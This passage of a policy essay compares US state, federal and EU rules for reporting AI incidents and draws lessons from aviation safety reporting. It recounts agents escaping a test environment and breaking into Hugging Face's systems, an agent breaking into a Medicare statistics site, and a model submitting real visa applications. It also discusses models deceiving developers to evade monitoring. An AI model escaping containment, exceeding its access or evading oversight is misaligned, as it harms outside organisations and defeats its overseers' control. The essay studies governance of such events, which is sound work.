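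- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output), or alters or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

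A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

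The states differ mainly on timing. California's reporting section, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can arguably start once an engineer has the facts, even if the lawyers are still debating how to classify the event. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then notify whichever authority can act on the risk,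 such as the police.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. These developers have to meet the shortest deadline, so California's 15-day limit will matter little from January 2027.

None of the states asks for much detail. A report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could comply without explaining the cause, which is what other companies would most want to know.

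The EU AI Act has a different trigger, the "serious incident", which it defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hiring software that discriminates could therefore cause a serious incident in Europe, but discrimination, however widespread, would not count as a critical safety incident in California.

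Two articles of the Act impose the duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must also provide a root-cause analysis.

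Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in certain regulated products, to notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents* explains. When the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared, this duty was due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, has since postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change in the package. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028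 for AI in regulated products. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, its reporting duty is in practice on hold until then. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows the states' four triggers but drops the words about death and bodily injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm and that the reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. If it passed, it would displace the reporting rules in all three state laws.

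| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code | EU Article 73 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident, usually without any need for harm |
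| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
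| Exempt from public-records law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Authorities have a duty of confidentiality | Authorities have a duty of confidentiality | Sponsor's summary mentions no exemption |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by member states | $1m per violation per day |
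| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Before two House committees since July 2026 |

The state fines apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500m in annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. The fines are small even for the largest developers. California can fine a developer at most $1m for one unreported incident, whereas in the worked example a $30m sanction for concealment was not enough to make reporting cheaper than concealing the incident.

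A second U.S. federal bill, Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further than any of these. The House bill would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce when a model tries to evade human oversight, get round safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to other systems. It would also require reports of some capabilities, such as an ability to speed up AI research with serious implications for national security or public safety. The Secretary would decide which models the duty covers. Fines could reach $2m a day. The bill would exempt reports from public-records requests and bar their use in court against the developer.

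### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident is a good test of these rules because most people would want a regulator to know about it, but neither Reuters nor *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, mentions anyone being hurt.

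Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Under the law, theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and a catastrophe means more than 50 casualties or $1bn of damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, but the agents did not necessarily deceive OpenAI by getting past its controls. Even if they did, the company could argue that its test was designed to provoke such behaviour, or that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

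New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same breach in January 2027 would probably go unreported there too. All three states also require large frontier developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The breach might appear in one of those summaries, but only if OpenAI had assessed it as bearing on catastrophic risk.

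OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters had such events in mind. But the notification does not show that the law required it. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and a company unsure whether the exemption applies may notify anyway. Article 73 would not have required a report, because an agent in a developer's own test is not a high-risk product on sale, and the rules for those products did not yet apply.

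Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours, because agents that leave their test environment and break into another company are hard to describe as under control. The bill's sponsors had the case in mind. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Houchin, who cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July. Moran's bill would very likely cover the breach too, if the Secretary had designated the model, because it lists unauthorised access to other systems as reportable.

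So the same event would require no report in California but a report within three days in Washington, largely because California's definition of loss of control includes the words "causing death or bodily injury".

### What a reporting rule has to settle

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers a framework for comparing reporting rules. Its seven dimensions are the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have materialised, how authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. Wei and Heim then use nine case studies from safety-critical industries to identify what AI incident reporting in the United States should take into account, including when to set mandatory thresholds and when to rely on voluntary channels.

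The goal comes first because it determines which events firms need to report. A government that wants to respond to emergencies needs fast reports of serious harm, delivered to an agency that can send help, but it doesn't need reports of near misses or a careful account of causes. A government that wants to prevent the next failure needs both kinds of information, and can wait longer for them. California's design suits emergency response, including its choice of who receives the reports. New York's legislature, however, wrote that reporting should let the government monitor effectively if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. A reporting requirement that usually applies only after a death or injury is poorly suited to that goal.

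### Harm or near miss

GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. GovAI notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms themselves and the companies that rogue agents had breached.

One reason to require reports of close calls is that luck can determine whether a fault causes harm. The agent has the same fault whether the clinics' backup is three weeks old or ten minutes old, but a rule that waits for harm would require a report only in the first case. Such a rule also collects less information, since faults usually produce many close calls for every disaster. The argument is stronger for the most dangerous AI failures, because a regulator cannot reasonably wait for several catastrophes to study what they have in common.

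"Could have caused harm" is hard to define because almost any software error could hurt someone through some chain of events. A law needs a narrower test, and there are at least three to choose from.

Moran's bill would require a developer to report a near miss if a serious incident was reasonably likely and failed to happen only because of something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as a third party's actions or a user's lack of skill. Suppose the same clause covered office software. The software company would have to report if the clinic happened to have a fresh backup, but not if the company's own agent had automatically made one before deleting anything. This limits the number of reports by leaving out cases where safeguards worked. But it also leaves out cases where four safeguards failed and the fifth held, which engineers elsewhere would badly want to know about.

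US rules require a medical device manufacturer to report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration if the device would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if the malfunction recurred. This test suits AI well because the same fault often recurs in every copy of the model that meets the same conditions. Engineers can also apply it by examining the fault itself, without reconstructing how close a particular patient came to harm.

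Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any event on a set list, including in-flight fires and flight control malfunctions, even if nobody is hurt. Operators can recognize these events without having to assess risk. A similar list for AI might include an agent entering an outside company's systems without permission, an agent switching off its own monitoring, and the theft of a model's weights. However, a list covers only failures somebody has already thought of, which is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. Using a list for the obvious cases and a recurrence test for the rest would cover more than either alone.

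### The case against low thresholds

More reports are not always better, because an agency has to read them. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and in one of every million tasks an agent bypasses a limit on its permissions. That is ten events a day, or 3,650 a year. If an official spends four hours on each report, the agency needs about eight full-time staff to read this one company's reports, before investigating any of them. Reporting can reach a much larger scale, as it has for medical devices, on which the Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports a year.

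Reporting also burdens the developer. The engineers who understand an incident are usually the ones who have to stop it, and a 72-hour deadline takes them away from that work. A report written in the first three days is likely to get the cause wrong. California, New York and Illinois allow amended reports, and Moran's bill requires supplementary ones. These later reports help with accuracy but add paperwork.

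Vague definitions make both problems worse. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the New York and Illinois laws define "loss of control". The term could cover both an agent that ignores one instruction and an agent that copies itself to a server abroad. This vagueness matters little when the definition also requires an injury, because few events cause one. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, so whether an event must be reported depends mostly on how "loss of control" is interpreted. Wei and Heim noted that no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025. If companies apply different definitions, differences between their reports may mostly reflect how cautious their lawyers are.

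Cautious lawyers have good reason to report too much. A company that is unsure whether it must report an event will compare the cost of filing with the fine it risks by not filing. Suppose a report costs $5,000 to prepare and the maximum fine is $1m. Filing is then cheaper if there is more than a one-in-200 chance that an authority will learn of the event, decide it was reportable and impose the full fine. If the fine is $1m a day and nobody notices for 30 days, the threshold falls to one in 6,000.

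That calculation leaves out claims by victims. Trivial events have no victims, so a company risks little by reporting them. But reporting an event that hurt many people may lead to claims far larger than any fine, so the company still has the same reasons to stay silent. A low threshold with high fines could therefore bring in many reports of harmless events but few additional reports of serious ones. Banks, which must report suspicious transactions and face fines for missing one, have had a similar problem. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that if the fines are too high, banks report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes the useful reports harder to find.

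These objections apply more to a badly drawn threshold than to near-miss reporting itself. A developer with 3,650 similar events a year could describe the first one in full, then send a count every three months and a new description only if the pattern changes. The states' quarterly summaries of internal risk already follow that schedule. The objections are a serious problem for Moran's capability triggers, however. A model that can help with offensive hacking has that ability every day, so it is unclear what event starts the seven-day clock or how many times a developer must report the same ability.

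### Testing and internal use

Second, GovAI recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Existing US law is weakest for these incidents. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a sector critical to national security, like civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and that reporting should be mandatory, but only after deployment. That limit made sense while test models stayed in their test environments. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems escaped theirs before release, and the harm to Hugging Face was no smaller because they were unreleased.

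The best reason to exempt tests from reporting is that a firm that must disclose what it finds has less reason to look, as Polinsky and Shavell pointed out. In tests, developers try to make models lie, cheat and escape so that they can correct the behaviour. If they had to report every success to the government, they might run fewer or gentler tests. This is presumably why all the US laws and bills exclude behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

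The exclusions differ in scope. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, deception in a test designed to elicit it never counts as a reportable incident. Moran's bill excludes behaviour only if the test alone elicited it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act after release. The last condition is sensible in principle but awkward to apply, because the developer has to predict the model's future behaviour to decide whether it must report, and it has an incentive to make the prediction that avoids a report.

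A rule based on where the effects occur would be easier to check. Developers could be exempt from reporting what a model does inside a sealed test, but they would have to report anything it does to an outside person or company, whatever the purpose of the test. A developer could then test as aggressively as it liked and would have to report only when containment failed, which would give it a reason to build better containment. The rule would miss some serious events inside the company, such as an agent quietly weakening the monitoring of other agents, so the list of reportable events would have to include those separately.

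### Developer or deployer

The state laws place the duty on the company that trained the model. The software company in the example almost certainly did not train one. It probably built its agent on a frontier developer's model, and New York's definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations in training. The frontier developer may never hear about the clinics. Even if it does, an agent that uses the bulk-deletion permission it was given is not obviously out of control. So nobody has to report, even if the patient with the penicillin allergy ends up in hospital.

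There are good reasons to start with developers: they are few, they have the technical staff, and a fault in one of their models can affect thousands of products. But the people who use a system usually see the harm first. Wei and Heim describe reporting systems as open to companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident. The three states allow this in a limited way. Members of the public can file reports, but the agency only "may" review them, whereas it must review reports from developers.

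The EU's AI Act extends the duty to report to deployers, the businesses or public bodies that use an AI system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. US rules for medical devices similarly divide reporting between hospitals and manufacturers. Hospitals report deaths to both the regulator and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which investigates and reports to the regulator. US crash-reporting rules for automated cars cover operators as well as manufacturers.

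For AI agents, the device model looks the most promising. The clinic would tell the software company, which would tell the model's developer if the model seemed to be at fault. Whoever could identify the cause would file the report, because a clinic cannot explain why an agent mistook incomplete records for duplicates. This works only if each company knows which company to tell next, and sometimes it doesn't. Outside researchers have alleged that agents linked to OpenAI were behind several further incidents, and a company that finds an unknown agent in its systems may not know whose it is. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of agents to the firms behind them. Without it, a victim may not know whom to notify, and a developer can truthfully say that it never learned of an incident.

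### A mandatory core and a voluntary channel

A government can make reporting mandatory for some events and voluntary for others. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw on reporting systems in other sectors to propose combining the two and letting ordinary citizens report as well. Mandatory reporting would cover the events that the government must not miss, and voluntary reporting would collect the much larger number whose value is hard to define in advance.

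Parts of this exist already. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. But they offer little in return, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that encouragement alone will not bring in many reports from firms that fear lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which a developer informally briefs an agency about a new capability or the early results of its own attempts to break a model. Companies are more likely to be frank in such a conversation than on a form, but they also choose what to discuss.

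The Hugging Face case shows the value and limits of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI made the breach public although California did not require a report. GovAI says that the limited, voluntary investigations of this and similar incidents identified concrete lessons, but that their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. Hugging Face also knew about the break-in by the time OpenAI disclosed it, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. When an escaped agent is caught before it reaches anyone else, its developer is freer to choose whether to disclose the incident.

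That is a reason to make reporting mandatory for the most serious kinds of near misses and leave the rest to a voluntary channel. New York could do this without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, including information about what happens after a critical safety incident. The reporting section of California's SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent as models improve.

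## Separating the collection of reports from investigation and enforcement

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised, saying that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. Its use of a public inbox suggests that a company willing to report an incident may not know whom to tell.

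Choosing which agency should receive reports is difficult because that agency may also want to investigate the cause or punish the firm. Firms will report more frankly to an agency that cannot punish them, but another agency must then do so, and it needs evidence too. In US aviation, separate agencies collect reports, investigate causes and punish firms, and people who want a reporting system for AI often cite this arrangement as a model.

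### Three agencies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, licenses pilots and airlines, and can fine them or suspend their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or make airlines adopt them. NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, collects confidential reports of mistakes and close calls through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

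The NASA system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in April 1976.

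Congress separated investigation for a different reason. The Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Some accidents happen because the FAA approved something it should not have. In 1974 Congress made the Board independent so that its investigators could criticise the FAA without answering to the same department.

### One report through the NASA system

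Suppose an airline captain mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, with no other aircraft nearby. The captain has ten days from the mistake, or from when they learned or should have learned of it, to send NASA a form describing what happened and why. NASA accepts later reports, but they don't protect the captain from penalties.

NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, first check whether the report describes an accident or a crime, since the system excludes both. NASA sends accident reports to the Safety Board and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still on them. In aviation law, an accident is roughly an event in which someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The captain's climb was neither an accident nor a crime, so the report stays in the system.

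The analysts then look for hazards that need fixing at once, such as two similar-sounding waypoints on the same route, and can send an alert without saying who reported the problem. They may phone the captain for details. They then cut off the strip of the form with the captain's name, stamp it with the date and send it back. To de-identify the rest of the report, they delete or blur dates, times and anything else that might reveal who wrote it. The remaining account goes into a database that anyone can search.

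Months later, the FAA notices the climb in radar data and opens a case. One of its regulations forbids it to use the NASA report, or anything derived from the report, in an enforcement action, but it can still prove the mistake from the radar data. The captain now produces the stamped strip. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the captain's licence if

- the mistake was inadvertent and not deliberate,
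- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the captain lacks the competence to fly, and
- the FAA has not found the captain in violation during the previous five years.

The captain gets this waiver for filing, whatever the report contains. The FAA never sees the report with a name on it, so the captain has nothing to gain by making the story more flattering. The waiver also holds if the FAA would have found out anyway. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount would be smaller in that case, since the confession saves the authorities less work. But a fixed promise is easier for a nervous pilot to understand, and it brings in more than 100,000 reports a year, some from people who file just in case. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

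NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover aviation accidents, and most AI reporting laws start to apply only at a similar point. California's duty to report, for example, usually applies only after someone has been hurt. The two kinds of system could therefore coexist. An AI version of NASA's system would collect the incidents that state laws leave out, without protecting a developer whose model had injured someone.

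### When the regulator is in the room

Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program under an agreement with the FAA and usually with the employees' union. An employee reports to the airline, and a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides by consensus how to respond. It might send the employee for extra training. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not fine the employee or suspend their licence. The programmes exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

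These programmes show that collection and enforcement do not have to be handled by separate organisations. The FAA's representative hears the details, but the agreement limits what the FAA may do with them. The airline also learns enough to fix the problem, whereas NASA cannot contact a reporter whose name it no longer has. However, employees have to trust an agreement that the parties can end, and some airlines' programmes have lapsed for a time when unions and management disagreed over discipline.

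The European Union similarly limits how aviation incident reports can be used. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report listed events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority, must send its first findings on any real safety risk within 30 days, and should normally finish its analysis within three months. Each country may choose its aviation regulator, its accident investigators or another independent body to receive the reports, but the recipient may not use them to attribute blame or liability. The regulation protects employees from both their employers and the state, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard for an obvious risk, though national criminal law still applies. Each country must also name a body to which employees can complain about retaliation.

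People have to trust the European authority to ignore what it knows. The NASA arrangement doesn't require that trust, because the FAA never has the information. However, the European authority can check whether the airline has fixed the problem and insist on a fix if it hasn't.

### Denmark in 2001

The most quoted evidence that protecting people who report mistakes leads to more reports comes from Denmark. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2000, the head of the controllers' association explained on national television why members did not report their mistakes. Parliament changed the law the next year, and the new system began in August. It made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential, and protected anyone who reported within 72 hours from punishment,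 except in cases involving an accident, sabotage, or negligence due to drugs or alcohol. People who failed to report or who leaked a report could face punishment.

Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and about 980 in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair later published these figures.

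The increase in reports of aircraft coming too close is more informative than the increase in total reports. The total of 980 must include many kinds of event that nobody used to report, so the 65-fold increase partly reflects a broader idea of what was worth reporting. Aircraft coming too close are the same kind of event in both years. If this happened about as often before the reform as after it, controllers had been reporting only about a third of these events.

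This comparison cannot show which part of the law worked, because confidentiality, immunity and punishment for silence all took effect on the same day, amid much publicity. A controller who wanted to avoid prosecution now had two reasons to report instead of one. The comparison also lacks a similar group of controllers who remained under the old rules. The figures don't show that flying became safer either, since more reports could mean more mistakes or just more honesty. But a jump this large within a day of the change is hard to explain any other way and is fair evidence that the old rules had kept controllers silent.

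### The accident board

After an accident the confidential schemes no longer apply, and the Safety Board takes over. It can issue subpoenas and take custody of wreckage. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the union to contribute technical staff because they know the aircraft best. It bars lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers from taking part. The Board alone writes the final report and states the probable cause. The FAA doesn't have to follow the Board's recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must answer them in writing within 90 days.

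A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), kept the Board's own reports out of the *Benavides* trial. It bars the use of any part of a Board report in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. Under the Board's regulations, the bar does not cover investigators' factual reports, because the Board's conclusions appear only in its own report. Investigators may also testify about what they saw and measured, but not about who was at fault.

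If a similar board investigated the deletion of the clinics' records, its finding that the developers had released the agent too early would be inadmissible at the patient's trial, but the logs, the list of permissions and the date of the March test would still be admissible. The patient's lawyer would have to reach the same conclusion from those facts, perhaps with a hired expert. This would make the patient's case harder to prove, but much less so than a privilege that also covered the facts. It would also let the company's engineers discuss the cause with investigators without handing the patient's lawyer a ready-made argument.

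The facts of an aviation accident survive because the operator has a duty to keep them. It must preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings, and its maintenance records until the Board releases them. It must also keep internal documents and memoranda about the accident, so an airline in the software company's position would break the law by deleting the engineer's memo.

### Who is protected, and from what

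Individuals benefit most from these schemes. NASA's report and strip protect the captain's licence. The airlines' programmes protect employees from the FAA and, usually, from their employer, and the Danish law protected controllers from prosecution. None of them cancels a passenger's claim against the airline. Proposals to copy aviation for AI often treat the AI company as the pilot, although its position is closer to the airline's.

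Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers it has broken a rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and carries out a lasting fix. The program applies only to inadvertent violations and protects the airline only from the FAA's own penalty, so an injured passenger can still sue.

Passengers' lawyers can sometimes get the confidential reports too. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* forbids the FAA to disclose reports from the Aviation Safety Action Program to the public unless it has removed details likely to identify the people or organisations that submitted them. But the ban applies to the FAA, so a plaintiff can ask the airline for the reports instead. In 1997, a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege protecting pilots' reports in a case about an American Airlines crash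 near Cali, Colombia. Another federal court refused to recognise one in 2008 and ordered Comair to produce the reports in a case about a jet that had crashed after taking off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky.

Airlines have kept their programmes going despite this uncertainty, possibly because their liability depends less on what the reports contain. For a death or injury on an international flight, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay proven losses up to roughly $200,000 a passenger without proof of fault. Above that amount, the airline avoids liability only if it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The convention also rules out punitive damages. A pilot's frank account therefore adds little to what the airline already owes. This explanation is only partial, because ordinary negligence law applies on domestic US flights. The software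 company, however, has no comparable liability rules anywhere, so its engineer's memo can determine whether the patient wins and whether the jury adds punitive damages.

In the worked example, a faithful copy of the NASA system would do little for the clinics' records. It would reject the company's report because patients were harmed. Suppose the government dropped that exclusion and kept the report completely secret, so that reporting left the chance of a claim at 20%. Reporting would then cost the company 0.2 × $10m + $0.5m = $2.5m, compared with $8m for silence, so the company would report. But the incident would cost it only a quarter of the $10m of harm done, and the patients would be no more likely to learn why their records had vanished. The aviation rule that accidents are never confidential prevents this outcome.

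The aviation model fits near misses much better. Suppose the clinics had a backup ten minutes old and nobody suffered any loss, but a regulator would fine the company $3m if it discovered the faulty permissions. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $600,000. If reporting costs $500,000 and earns a waiver, the company saves an expected $100,000 by reporting. A simpler form would widen that thin margin. Because there are no victims to compensate, the waiver costs the public only the fine.

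An AI reporting scheme could also protect individual engineers, as aviation schemes protect pilots. An engineer could report a failure directly to a neutral body, whether or not the company wanted to report it. The FAA's waiver protects a pilot's licence, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, so they would need protection from dismissal instead. The law would therefore have to bind employers, as the EU's aviation regulation does. Reports would also be harder to de-identify than in aviation, because a hundred crews might have misheard the same clearance, while perhaps only six people know about a particular AI test.

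### Who receives AI reports

The state laws only partly separate collecting reports from enforcement. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General sues for the fines, but the office may pass reports to other state agencies. In Illinois, one of the two recipients is the Attorney General, who also enforces the law.

In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and enforces the rules, and the Hugging Face breach was an early test of this arrangement. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although the law may not have required the disclosure. Another company might conclude that OpenAI should have written a fuller report, or that it should not have reported at all. The AI Office could make the first conclusion more likely by saying publicly what was missing from the disclosure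 and what OpenAI would have gained from a complete one.

The US federal government started to build its own reporting channel in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that prompted it. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process.

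Michael's system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders told AI companies at a meeting that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", although they did not discuss any new rules there. One of those leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an enforcement agency. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government.

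The official who will receive the reports has also promised to punish uncooperative firms. Firms may still report, because threats can work when a firm expects the government to find out anyway. A large developer that depends on good relations with Washington also has reasons to cooperate with the task force. But the threat is vague about both the offence and the penalty. Pilots can look up exactly what they gain by reporting within ten days, but a developer has no such guide when deciding whether to tell Michael about an embarrassing near miss. Its lawyers will probably recommend a short report.

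The day after the task force met, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if the main cause was an outsider's malicious instructions. Near misses are a separate category, and developers can share both these and control incidents with the three agencies.

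This is the closest thing the United States has to a NASA system for AI. NIST in particular cannot fine anyone, and it has the technical staff to make sense of a report. But unlike the FAA's regulation, which stops the FAA from using reports, voluntary guidance cannot stop a prosecutor or another agency from using what a developer sends in. NIST's independence is also less secure than NASA's was in 1976. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes how a White House office asked officials at that department's AI center to report to it informally, raising concerns about the center's independence. A technical agency's lack of enforcement powers will not do much to reassure a developer that expects its reports to reach the White House within a week.

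### Keeping the evidence

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could file its "short and plain statement" and let the logs expire a few days later. An AI investigator who arrived late might then find no evidence, whereas an aviation investigator would still find most of the wreckage.

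*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. When an older AI system fails on a single input, investigators can examine that input and the output. An agent fails over a long series of steps, so investigators need the messages it received, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, which agents it passed work to, and which version of each component was running. Copies of an agent may run in parallel on machines whose clocks disagree, which makes even the order of events uncertain.

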